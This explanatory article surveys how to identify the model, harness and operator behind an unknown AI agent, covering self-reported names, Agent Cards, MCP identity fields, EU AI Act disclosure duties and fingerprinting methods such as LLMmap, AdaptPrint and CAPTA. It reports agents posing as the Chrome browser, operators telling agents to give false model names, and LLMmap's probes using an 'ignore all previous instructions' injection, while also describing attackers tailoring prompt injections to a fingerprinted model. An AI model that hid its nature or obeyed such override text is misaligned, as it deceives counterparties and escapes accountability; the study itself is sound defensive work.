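# Identifying which model and developer lie behind an unknown AI agent

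## What lies behind an AI agent, and how much of it shows?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Agents browse websites, write and run code, answer customers and negotiate prices, and much of this work involves services and other agents with which they have no earlier connection. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) cites a count by the bot-detection company DataDome of more than 6.6 billion requests from AI agents in one month of the second quarter of 2026. Those who deal with an agent see its messages and actions, but not the model that produced them, the software around the model, or the people responsible for the result. Identifying an unknown agent means inferring these from the outside or obtaining trustworthy evidence of them.

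Suppose a laboratory buys its supplies through an AI agent. In reply to the agent's request for quotations, the agent of a supplier the laboratory has never dealt with offers forty cases of a reagent at 12 per cent below the usual price, open until this evening. The laboratory would like to know who it is dealing with before its agent accepts. Agents already trade this way on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the company, which develops the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week without human intervention. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

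### The layers behind one agent

In *AgentTrace* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents from their tool use, the definition of an agent has four parts:

$$A = \langle M, P, T, O \rangle$$

*M* is the underlying model, *P* the system instructions, *T* the external tools, and *O* the orchestration, meaning the code that parses the model's output, checks its format and retries after errors. Everything except *M* belongs to the harness, the software around the model. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) divides an agent into only two parts, a base model and a system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation), on the grounds that prompts change much more often than fine-tuned models do.

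Organisations stand behind these technical parts, so the laboratory's question splits into at least eight.

| Layer | What the laboratory would ask |
|---|---|
| Model family | Is this a Claude model or a GPT model? |
| Exact version | Is it Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Opus 5? |
| Fine-tuned variant | Has someone trained the released model further, say on old sales letters? |
| Harness | Which instructions, tools and control software surround the model? |
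| Inference host | Whose computers run the model? |
| Operator | Who runs the agent and can switch it off? |
| Principal | On whose behalf does it negotiate? |
| Model developer | Who trained the model? |

Answering one of these questions rarely settles another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Frontier developers and Chinese companies run their own models, while most of the other agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Many operators therefore use the same model family, and a laboratory that recognised GPT in the supplier's prose would learn very little about who runs the agent. Nine of the 30 agents also let customers choose among models from different providers, so the same supplier could send an offer written by GPT on Monday and one written by Claude on Tuesday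 without changing its instructions or price list.

Businesses build agents with HubSpot's Breeze by filling in templates. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot the orchestration, and the business its own configuration. Staufer and colleagues describe the deployed agent as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see what the other contributed. Breeze also selects the model automatically, so a supplier that used it might honestly be unable to tell the laboratory which model version wrote its offer.

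### What reaches the buyer

The laboratory can read the text of the offer and of every later message, and it can time the replies. If the supplier's agent sends requests to the laboratory's ordering system, the laboratory can also record these tool calls: the arguments the agent supplied, whether the call succeeded, and how the agent reacted if it failed. *AgentTrace* treats these calls as the visible record, a sequence of pairs of arguments and outcomes, with the model's private reasoning hidden. Some messages carry a digital signature, and some come with metadata, such as an Agent Card. An Agent Card is the file in which an agent describes itself under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents.

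An outsider has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the supplier's instructions to its agent, or the logs of the operator and the host. Google's early A2A specification lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged information without revealing their internals. The shortened card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference has fields for a name, a description, interfaces, a version and skills. The version is the agent's, and no field names the underlying model.

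Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in the Index have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six use identification strings that resemble those of the Chrome browser, which makes their requests look like a person's. An observer may therefore have to establish that it is dealing with an agent before it can ask which one. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor, a legitimate agent and a scraping bot apart. That is too strong for the seven agents whose developers publish stable identification strings and address ranges, but it fits most of the others.

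### Claims, behaviour and proofs

Evidence about the supplier's agent can take the form of a claim, of behaviour or of a proof.

A claim is anything the agent or its operator states, such as a model name in a message or an entry in an Agent Card. It can be as precise as the claimant likes and takes no effort to make, and a false claim looks the same as a true one. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that ask attacking agents for their model's name and collect samples of their writing. They use the declared name if it passes some checks and otherwise classify the writing. When they instructed agents to give a false name, the declared names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

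An agent's behaviour gives evidence of which model it runs on, whether or not the agent describes itself. Yan and colleagues asked each model twenty times to pick a colour of the rainbow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red every time, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue every time. The question distinguishes DeepSeek from GPT but not GPT from Claude, so a practical test needs several such questions, and the best match it finds may still be wrong.

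A proof is a record that the recipient can check against a cryptographic key or a hardware certificate. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. The receiving site can check the signature against a published key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it can't tell which model version was used. For that it would need an attestation, which is signed evidence of what software or model is running.

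In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify the models behind coding agents from the agents' behaviour. They present the results as evidence about a service's claim, not as attestation. They add that a claim may concern a model family, a version, a deployed service or the routing of a single request, and that evidence at one level does not prove the others. The supplier's offer could have a valid signature and still contain a false statement about the model.

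### How one observes, and what one asks

Observation is active when the observer chooses the inputs and reads the replies. The laboratory's agent observes actively if it asks the supplier's agent a question written to help identify it. It observes passively if it only reads correspondence that it did nothing to steer. Pasquini and colleagues treat the visibility of the model's output as a separate matter. They call observation blind when the observer sees only the effects of an agent's actions, as a server's owner does when an unknown agent breaks in.

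Identification means picking the model that wrote a given offer from a set of candidates, such as the 25 in *CAPTA*. Verification tests a claim that an agent runs on one named model, such as a supplier's statement that its agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* adds the task of matching two conversations to the same hidden combination of model and prompt. The laboratory would need this if it suspected that two rival bids came from one agent under two names, and it could succeed without learning which model the agent used.

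For identification it matters a great deal whether the list of candidates is complete. *AgentTrace* works with a closed set, in which the true model is known to be on the list:

$$\hat{M} = F(Q), \qquad \hat{M} \in \{M_1, \dots, M_N\}$$

Here *Q* is the collection of observed traces and *F* the rule that turns them into a name. The rule always returns a name from the list. If the supplier's agent ran on a model released last week, *F* would still return one of the older models, and nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake. In an open set the true model may be missing, and the method needs a way to decline. Wang and colleagues build this into verification. Their detector first decides whether the behaviour *X* resembles any registered model closely enough to accept. If it does, they compare the best match with the set 𝓜(*c*) of models that the claim *c* allows:

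$$V(c, X) = \begin{cases} \text{supports the claim} & \text{accepted, } \hat{M} \in \mathcal{M}(c) \\ \text{contradicts the claim} & \text{accepted, } \hat{M} \notin \mathcal{M}(c) \\ \text{unknown} & \text{not accepted} \end{cases}$$

On 24 models, their closed-set accuracy was between 91 and 99 per cent, depending on the harness. In the harder setting, where they mixed in unregistered models from the same families, balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each class equal weight, was about 80 per cent. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of the drop in performance. The laboratory should still rely on the lower one, since nobody can give it a complete list of the models that a stranger might use.

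### One address, several models

An endpoint, the address to which software sends requests, can lead to more than one model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a current example. Several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, have safety classifiers that can decline a request. An operator who uses Anthropic's programming interface can have a declined request run on another Claude model within the same call. The operator can use the substitute Anthropic recommends or name up to three of its own. Later turns of that conversation can then go straight to the substitute for about an hour, though Anthropic warns that the requested model may return at any time. If a classifier intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the substitute continues from the text already sent, so one message can contain text from two models.

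This becomes more complicated when an agent hands parts of its task to sub-agents. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that fallback happens separately for each agent, so only the sub-agent that received the refusal moves to the other model. The supplier's agent might have one sub-agent check stock and another draft the offer, and the two might run on different models, either by design or because of fallback.

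The operator can see all of this. The response names the model that answered, and a usage record lists each attempt. Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model served each generation. In Claude's own apps, where switching is on by default, users see a notice and a label, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. But the laboratory gets its text from the supplier, and has no sign that the model changed unless the supplier passes the label on.

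The laboratory could cause the change itself. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on requests in areas such as toxicology that could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends. If the supplier has configured fallback, a technical enough question about the reagent's toxicity might trigger a switch away from the model the laboratory is trying to identify.

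OpenAI also reroutes some requests away from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to its page *Cyber Safety*. When OpenAI wrote the page, an alpha version of its command-line tool notified users of the rerouting, and OpenAI planned to add the notice to other clients within days. Wang and colleagues consider undisclosed substitution, in which a provider, a reseller or a compromised router serves a different model under the advertised name. In any of these cases, messages from one address may come from two models, so a correct identification in one conversation may not hold for a later one.

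### Who wants to know

The model behind an agent can affect what its counterparties pay or receive. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic secretly had the small model Haiku 4.5 bargain for some participants and the stronger Opus 4.5 for others. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price was $12. Participants rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model represented them. The pilot involved only volunteers from one company, but it gives the laboratory a reason to ask which model it is bargaining against.

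Defenders of computer systems want to track particular models and harnesses across attacks, and to test their defences against the software they encounter. Auditors check whether a service delivers the model its customers pay for.

Attackers can also benefit from identifying an agent's model. Yan and colleagues consider a malicious online service that uses this knowledge to choose a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in content that the agent reads) suited to the model's weaknesses. Such a service could also show agents false promotions or product descriptions while showing human visitors the genuine page. The supplier's agent can likewise put the same sort of questions to the laboratory's agent.

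## What does an agent declare about itself, and is it true?

The laboratory could begin by asking the supplier's agent which model it runs on. Yan and colleagues tried this with 25 models before evaluating their own method. They asked each one "What model are you?" through its API, collected ten answers, and compared every answer by hand with the model they had requested.

| What the answer contained | Answers out of 250 | Share |
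|---|---|---|
| The exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 32 | 12.8% |
| Only the right developer or family | 109 | 43.6% |
| A wrong model from the right developer | 26 | 10.4% |
| A model from another developer | 63 | 25.2% |

Of the 25 models, only Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3 ever gave their exact names, and they did so in all 20 of their answers. Four Qwen models answered only "Qwen" in 39 of 40 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in all ten of its answers, and Claude-Sonnet-5 called itself GPT-5 in all ten.

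The answers were better on the easier question of who developed the model, with about 75 per cent (187 of 250) naming the right developer or family. Asking again does little to improve on that, because several of these models repeated the same mistake. The laboratory learns no more from ten answers by DeepSeek-V4-Flash than from one. If each answer were an independent draw with a 75 per cent chance of being right, a majority of ten answers would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

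A mistake this stable has some value as a fingerprint. An observer who had already seen DeepSeek-V4-Flash call itself "gpt-4o-mini" could treat that answer as a behavioural hint of DeepSeek and ignore what it claims, though the real gpt-4o-mini might well give the same answer.

Yan and colleagues questioned the models directly, but the supplier's agent runs inside a harness that may contain instructions telling it what name to give. The 8 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often deployed agents identify themselves correctly.

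### Where the wrong names come from

A language model generates its own name as it generates any other text, from patterns learned in training and from its instructions, because it can't look the name up. Developers gather most of the training text before they release the model, and often before they have chosen its name, so the text contains a lot about older models but very little about the new one. Unless the developer teaches the model its name in a later stage of training, or someone writes the name into its instructions, any name it gives is a guess.

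Many of the answers in the table fit this explanation, because a model that had learned about its family but not about itself would give only the family name or a predecessor's name. But Yan and colleagues did not test the causes, and a developer may also train a model to give only its family name, such as "Qwen".

Training on text that other models wrote is another likely cause of false claims. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to make models reveal their hidden instructions, found that 11 of 41 models (26.8 per cent) claimed to come from a developer other than their own. Five claimed OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one of these, depending on how the researchers approached them. The false claims came from models by ByteDance, Mistral, StepFun and AllenAI, among others. The paper attributes these claims to the dominance of text from prominent laboratories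 in the material other developers use to fine-tune their models.

*STEMMA* (2026), which tests how consistently models identify themselves under adversarial questioning, similarly found that when models claimed to come from another organisation, most named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some questions produced false identities more often than others.

These patterns are suggestive but don't settle the cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also among the companies people write about most. A model with no particular exposure to their models' output might still name one of them because "an AI model made by" so often precedes those names. A few answers fit neither explanation well. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its developer, and ByteDance's UI-TARS named Alibaba Cloud.

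Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger model, would have the same effect. If some of those answers contain the stronger model's name, the new model can learn it. Such answers can also enter the training data by accident, because people post their conversations with chatbots on the web. A wrong name therefore can't show whether a developer copied from a competitor deliberately, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers are weak evidence that DeepSeek trained it on OpenAI's outputs.

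A company that fine-tunes another developer's openly released model may also leave unchanged the model's original answer about what it is. The agent would then wrongly give the original model's name as its own, which would help a laboratory that wants to know how the agent was built.

### When the name comes from the instructions

Models often give the right name because their instructions contain it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models would correct a question that assumed the wrong family, such as a GPT model being asked which version of Claude it was. The models in the paper's main studies all appeared to have instructions in their web interfaces that told them who they were. Through the API, chatgpt-4o-latest, ostensibly the same model as the web interface's GPT-4o, was often confused about its identity, especially when asked about Claude. Google's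 gemini-2.0-flash showed similar confusion.

Both models are old, but the experiment shows how much the answer can depend on the wording of the question. Asking "Which version of Claude are you?" already suggests that the model is Claude. "Which model are you?" is a better question, though Yan and colleagues' results show that it may reveal little.

The operator writes the agent's instructions and can put any name in them. A supplier might call its agent Nora and tell it never to discuss the underlying model, for ordinary commercial reasons. It might also tell the agent to say it runs on a more capable model than it does, much as Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give false names.

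The instructions can also become wrong by accident. For example, the supplier's instructions may correctly state that the agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5. If a request then falls back to Opus 5, that model may receive the same instructions and identify itself as Opus 5.5. An operator that switches to a cheaper model and forgets to edit the prompt would cause the same error.

### What an Agent Card contains

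The laboratory's agent may have read a description of its counterpart before the two exchange any messages. An agent that uses the A2A protocol publishes its Agent Card as a file at a standard location on its domain, where other agents can fetch it. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, version 1.0 of the protocol requires these fields:

- a name, a description and a version
- the supported interfaces, each with an address, a transport method and a protocol version
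- the agent's capabilities and its default input and output formats
- its skills, each with an identifier, a name, a description and tags

The operator can add a provider, a link to documentation, security schemes, signatures and an icon. Even with these additions, the card has no field for the model, and neither did the pre-1.0 format in Google Cloud's documentation. Storyteq, which publishes cards for its own agents, warns readers of its documentation not to expect information about model selection there.

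An operator can still mention the model in the free-text description, as in the invented card below for a fictional supplier's agent.

| Line in the card | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name: "Quotation Agent" | What the operator calls the agent | Whether other agents use the same name |
| Description: "Sells laboratory reagents. Runs on Claude Opus 5.5." | That whoever wrote the card makes this claim | Which model writes the offers |
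| Provider: "Northfield Reagents" | Which organisation the card's writer names | Whether Northfield runs the agent, or exists |
| Version: "1.0.0" | Almost nothing | Which model version is in use, and whether it has changed |
| Interface: an address on Northfield's domain, protocol version 1.0 | Where the laboratory can send a message to test the connection | Whose computers run the model |
| Skill: "Quote for bulk orders" | A service the laboratory can ask for | Whether the agent does it well, and whether the goods exist |

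The laboratory can test the last two lines by sending a message and asking for a quotation, but it has no comparable test for the provider or the model. A card found on Northfield's own domain probably comes from someone with access to that domain. If the laboratory already knows which domain is Northfield's, the card's location ties it to Northfield more firmly than the provider line does. A signature on the card can strengthen this link.

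The version line is easy to misread because the programmer may never have chosen the number. In Docs.rs' *ra2a 0.10.0*, the documentation of a library for building A2A agents, a new card has the version "1.0.0" and no provider until the programmer changes them. Two unrelated suppliers could publish the same version number just because both used this library. A supplier could also replace its model every month without changing the number.

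The provider field is also ambiguous. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines it as the service provider of the agent. If a business builds an agent from another company's template, the provider might be the business or the template's maker. It could also be the model developer, if whoever filled in the card understood "provider" that way.

Google Cloud's reference also has a setting for an extended card, which an agent can offer to callers that authenticate themselves. A supplier could use it to give established customers details it withholds from the public, including the agent's model. The laboratory would have to identify itself before learning anything more about the supplier.

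### Identity in the Model Context Protocol

Agents also describe themselves when they use tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The program offering the tools is the server, and the part of the AI application that calls them is the client. If the laboratory lets suppliers' agents submit quotations through an MCP tool, its ordering system is the server and each supplier's agent connects as a client.

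Under the earlier specification from Model Context Protocol (2025), the client and server identified themselves once, at the start of a connection. The client had to open with a message that stated its protocol version, its capabilities and, in a field called clientInfo, what software it was. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed this handshake. Every request now carries the protocol version and capabilities, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). Clients should also include clientInfo in each request, and servers should put a matching field, serverInfo, in each result, but neither field is compulsory.

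The laboratory may encounter both arrangements for some time. According to *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, Model Context Protocol's guide for programmers who use its TypeScript software, clients still perform the old handshake by default.

Both clientInfo and serverInfo can contain a name, title, version, description, website and icons. GenMCP, a software library with definitions generated from the official schema, lists these six fields and no field for a model. The example client in the July announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) is called "my-app", version "1.0". Such an entry describes the harness, or part of it. A coding tool that lets its users choose between Claude and GPT could send the same clientInfo for either.

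According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), both fields are self-reported and "not verified by the protocol". They exist for display, logging and debugging, and software should not use them to make security decisions or change its behaviour. An agent can also leave them out. The TypeScript software serves requests without clientInfo and rejects only entries in the wrong format, so the laboratory's system would accept a false name if it were formatted correctly.

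The July revision also makes it harder to follow one client over time. A server must not carry over a client's identity from an earlier request, even on the same connection. If the first of two requests includes the name "northfield-sales" and the second has no name, the laboratory's system has no basis in the protocol for attributing both to Northfield. In a tool call, the new Mcp-Name web header contains the name of the tool, not the client.

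### The one field that names a model

MCP does have a standard field for a model's name, in a feature called sampling, which lets a server request output from a model through the client. For example, while handling a quotation, the laboratory's ordering system could ask the supplier's client to have a model summarise the delivery terms. The client would return the summary with a field called "model", which the Java documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.CreateMessageResult*, defines as the name of the model that generated the message. An example from Model Context Protocol (2025) gives a full, dated version name for Claude 3 Sonnet, which is much more precise than anything in the Agent Card.

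The client still supplies the name, which applies only to the text the server requested. A different model may be running the negotiation. The server can suggest a model and state how much weight to give cost, speed and intelligence, as an example from Model Context Protocol (2026) shows, but the client has full discretion over the choice, according to GenMCP's copy of the official description. The client might use a cheap model for a short summary and keep a stronger one for bargaining. It should also tell its user about the request beforehand, so the supplier may notice that the laboratory is asking.

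The July revision also deprecates sampling, so it will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. If a server needs a model, the project advises calling a model provider directly. A laboratory that followed this advice would know which model it had requested for its own summaries but would learn nothing about the supplier's model.

### User-agent strings and registries

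Any program that requests a web page can send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program and often its version. The sender chooses the text, so some agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* can pass for the Chrome browser. An agent built on a common programming library may send the library's default string, which reveals one component of the harness but nothing about the operator.

A string is stronger evidence when the developer also publishes the network addresses from which its agents connect, as some developers in the Index do. The laboratory can then check whether a request carrying the string comes from one of those addresses. If it does, the developer's systems probably sent it; if not, the sender has probably copied the string. A match identifies the product, but not which of its many customers is using it or, where the product offers several models, which one the customer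 selected.

Public registries list agents so that others can find them. How much a listing adds depends on what the registry checks before it accepts an entry. If it only copies Northfield's Agent Card, the laboratory has no more reason to believe the card's claims. If it made Northfield prove control of its domain or show its company registration, the listing would support the provider line. The claim about Claude Opus 5.5 would remain as uncertain as before, because neither check shows which model answers.

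Researchers can compile a catalogue independently of the operators, as Staufer and colleagues did for the Index. Such a catalogue describes products as they were on a particular date. The laboratory could use it to learn how HubSpot's Breeze generally works, but not how one reagent supplier configured it last month.

### What the law requires

The European Union requires some disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act, which sets transparency duties for certain AI systems, has applied since 2 August 2026. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the article divides these duties between providers, who develop a system and place it on the market, and deployers, who use one. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside the EU.

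The duty closest to the laboratory's question is in Article 50(1). According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are interacting with an AI system. CMS add that no notice is necessary where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. In June, before the European Commission adopted its final guidelines, Sidley wrote that the duty covers systems such as chatbots and voice assistants, but not systems such as spam filters and automated translation tools.

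If the supplier's agent writes to a purchasing officer at the laboratory, Article 50(1) entitles her to know that she is dealing with an AI system. The obligation falls on the agent's provider, which may not be the supplier. If the supplier built its agent from HubSpot's templates, HubSpot is probably the provider and the supplier a deployer. A supplier that developed its own agent could be both provider and deployer.

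If the agent exchanges messages only with the laboratory's agent, Article 50(1) does not seem to apply, because no natural person interacts with it directly. The article is harder to apply when a provider designs a sales agent to deal with whoever answers, human or AI, or when a purchasing officer follows a negotiation between two agents and steps in at the end. The wording refers to what the system is intended to do, so an agent also meant for human customers would probably need to be able to identify itself as AI. This is an inference from the wording, and a court or regulator might interpret it differently.

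Article 50(2) may apply to more dealings between agents than Article 50(1), because it does not depend on a human recipient in the same way. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark that content in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to whyaiman's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force*. A mark on the supplier's offer could show the laboratory's agent that an AI system had generated the text, but it would not have to identify the system.

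The remaining duties in Article 50 have little to do with a quotation for reagents. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*. They must also label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Article 50 does not require the supplier to tell the purchasing officer or the laboratory's agent which model wrote the offer.

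## Can chosen questions reveal the model?

A laboratory that does not trust the supplier's account of its agent can question the agent and compare its answers with those of known models, a method called active fingerprinting. The answers need not be true, but one model has to give them consistently and other models have to answer differently.

The idea comes from network security, where the program nmap identifies a remote computer's operating system by sending it unusual packets and looking up the responses in a catalogue. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) applied the idea to language models two years before the decoy services of *Say Shibboleth*. The tool sends eight questions to an application and infers from the replies which model it runs on. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and later methods use it as a baseline.

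### How LLMmap's eight questions were chosen

Let *v*(*q*) be the reply of model version *v* to question *q*, and let *s* be everything the operator has put around the model, such as a system prompt, a temperature setting (which controls how random the output is) or a step that retrieves documents. With *d* as a measure of how far apart two replies are, a good question makes the first of these averages large and the second small:

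$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(v(q),\,v'(q))\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(v(q)),\,s'(v(q)))\big]$$

The first compares different models, and the second compares one model with itself under different operators. "What's your name?" does badly on the second, because the answer changes when a supplier names its agent Nora. "Who created you?" does better, because fewer system prompts change the answer.

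Pasquini and colleagues collected about fifty promising questions, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. They then ran a greedy search. At each step they added every remaining question in turn to those already chosen, trained a classifier on the replies, and kept the question that raised accuracy most. A question that is weak by itself can earn a place this way if it separates models that the others confuse. The search produced these eight:

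| Question, paraphrased | What differs between models |
|---|---|
| Who created you? (with injection) | The developer named, rightly or wrongly |
| How do I build a bomb? | The wording of the refusal |
| How large is your training dataset? | The details, often invented |
| True or false: climate change is a pressing issue | The phrasing of a trained opinion |
| What is your data cutoff date? | The date, or the excuse for not giving one |
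| Which model are you exactly? (with injection) | The name given |
| A greeting in French, English and Spanish | The language of the reply |
| Is 9/11 real? (with injection) | The phrasing of a trained opinion |

"With injection" means that the question follows a string of stray punctuation and an order to ignore all previous instructions. In one comparison, the injection raised accuracy by 4 per cent because it made the replies depend less on the operator's prompt. It did little for the bomb question, which aligned models refuse under almost any prompt.

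Two of the eight questions ask the model about its name or maker, and even a wrong answer helps identify the model. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the Phi-3-medium models correctly gave their name as Phi.

### From eight replies to one name

LLMmap uses an embedding model to convert each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. It joins each question's list with its reply's and compresses the result to 384 numbers. A neural network then combines the eight results into a single vector, the application's signature. The network ignores the order of the questions and is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

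To train it, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications built on 42 models, with 75 configurations for each model. They tested it with system prompts and templates absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising how a model behaves under one prompt.

In the closed-set version, a final layer converts the signature into one of the 42 names. The tool was right 95.3 per cent of the time with all eight questions and about 90 per cent with the first three. It was least accurate, at about 85 per cent, on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with another company's fine-tuned version. All 42 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are better evidence that the method works than of how accurate it is on current models.

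Adding a forty-third model to this version would mean training it again. The second version drops the final layer. Its training uses pairs of signatures, and it learns to place two signatures close together if they come from the same model and far apart if they don't. To register a new model, the observer asks it the eight questions under several configurations and stores the average signature. An unknown application then gets the name of the stored signature *u*ᵢ closest in direction to its own signature *u*:

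$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_i \; \frac{u \cdot u_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert}$$

This version identified the models it was trained on with 91 per cent accuracy. For models left out of training and registered afterwards, accuracy was 81.2 per cent, and it was about the same for ten newer models. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get, because new models come out much more often than anyone wants to retrain the network.

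Pasquini and colleagues call this version open-set, but in all these tests the catalogue contained the right model. Recognising that a model had no entry was a separate task. A fixed limit on the distance to the nearest signature worked badly because typical distances vary from model to model, so they trained a second classifier on six summary statistics of the distances to all the stored signatures, such as their mean, minimum and variance. It was right 82.3 per cent of the time in a test where half the cases had an entry, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

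*DistDNA* (2026) trains its rejection rule on near misses. It removes a registered model from the catalogue but keeps that model's closest rival, which gives the rule a convincing wrong match to train on. It reports more than twice as many accepted and correct identifications as LLMmap's released detector made.

### Questions that fit the conversation

Some of LLMmap's eight questions, such as whether 9/11 was real, would be unusual for a reagent sales agent, and a filter might block them. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested all eight against filters of the kind that commercial services use. One filter flagged three questions as prompt injection, and another flagged four as attempts to bypass safety rules. A third checked whether each question was relevant to the service, using 18 different system prompts, and rejected 133 of the 144 combinations of question and prompt. If the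 supplier had a filter like that, the laboratory would mostly get the same polite refusal. On a Claude model with fallback, the bomb question might also cause the substitute model to answer.

LLMmap can work with ordinary questions. Pasquini and colleagues also trained it on sets of 30 prompts drawn at random from a public collection of everyday instructions, such as recommending a film or comparing two kinds of car. Accuracy still reached 90 per cent, but only with many more questions than the chosen eight. Most of these prompts would also be off-topic for a reagent supplier.

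AdaptPrint generates new questions for each service. If the laboratory used it on the supplier, an auxiliary model would first write a realistic customer request, perhaps asking which of two solvent grades to order given limited storage and a tight deadline. The request should call for a judgement within a few fixed constraints, because even one model's answers to a request for a poem would vary too much, and nearly all models would answer a simple factual question the same way.

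The supplier's reply then serves as material for three comparisons:

1. In direct probing, AdaptPrint puts the same request to every candidate model and compares the replies with the supplier's.
2. In continuation probing, it cuts the supplier's reply at three points. It gives each candidate the text up to the cut, presents it as the candidate's own interrupted answer, and compares the continuation with what the supplier's agent actually wrote.
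3. In follow-up probing, the auxiliary model writes a natural next question about something in the reply. The supplier's agent answers it, and so does each candidate after reading the same conversation.

The last two are meant to deal with the supplier's hidden instructions, which shaped the reply but which the candidates don't have. A long passage of the supplier's own text gives the candidates some of the missing context. In a preliminary test with four small models, each model generally assigned higher probability to its own text than the other three did. This supports the idea that a reply carries information about its model even when the prompt is unknown.

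Each comparison produces a score *A*, which is half similarity of meaning (from embeddings) and half the proportion of short word sequences that the two texts share. AdaptPrint keeps the best two of the three continuation scores, and a candidate's total is

$$V(m) = \tfrac14\big[A_{\text{direct}} + A_{\text{cont},1} + A_{\text{cont},2} + A_{\text{follow-up}}\big]$$

Li and colleagues tested 12 hidden models under the 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. With three opening requests (six messages to the service), AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6 per cent of cases and in the top five in 92.1 per cent. With only one opening request, it ranked the right model first in 56 to 66 per cent. LLMmap scored 36.6 per cent in the same test, far below its original result.

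That comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because their reference answers all came from one general system prompt. When they could use references from the other services' prompts and the list was cut to 12 candidates, LLMmap rose to 57.4 per cent. ZeroPrint, which uses code-completion questions, rose from 48.1 to 78.2 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent for AdaptPrint. AdaptPrint's lead over its best rival fell from 32.5 to 8.8 percentage points. Its main advantage seems to be that it does not need references collected under prompts like the supplier's, and the laboratory has no such references.

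The method does worst on models with unusual habits. Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 writes much longer replies than most, so even good matches share only a small proportion of their word sequences. Using a measure that corrects for length, Li and colleagues identified it in 13 of 18 cases, but overall accuracy fell to 32.4 per cent when they applied that measure to every model. AdaptPrint also relies on the same model answering throughout. A router is more likely to send its two messages to the same model because they are consecutive and on one topic, but it may still send them to different ones.

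### A CAPTCHA with no right answer

LLMmap and AdaptPrint both need replies in prose, which an online service may never receive. If the supplier's agent submits its offer through the laboratory's ordering system, the system receives only the fields the agent fills in. Yan and colleagues designed CAPTA for this situation. It imitates a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the agent makes its first request, the service responds with multiple-choice questions about preferences, presented as a verification step. It accepts any answer and then completes the request.

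The questions have to divide the models. Yan and colleagues generated 275 of them and had seven models list possible answers to each. They then scored every question by how little the lists overlapped:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{\bar{n}}{7}$$

The value *n̄* is the average number of models, out of seven, that proposed each valid answer to a question. The score is 0 if all seven models produce the same list and 6/7, or about 0.86, if no two models share an answer. The five best questions averaged 0.79.

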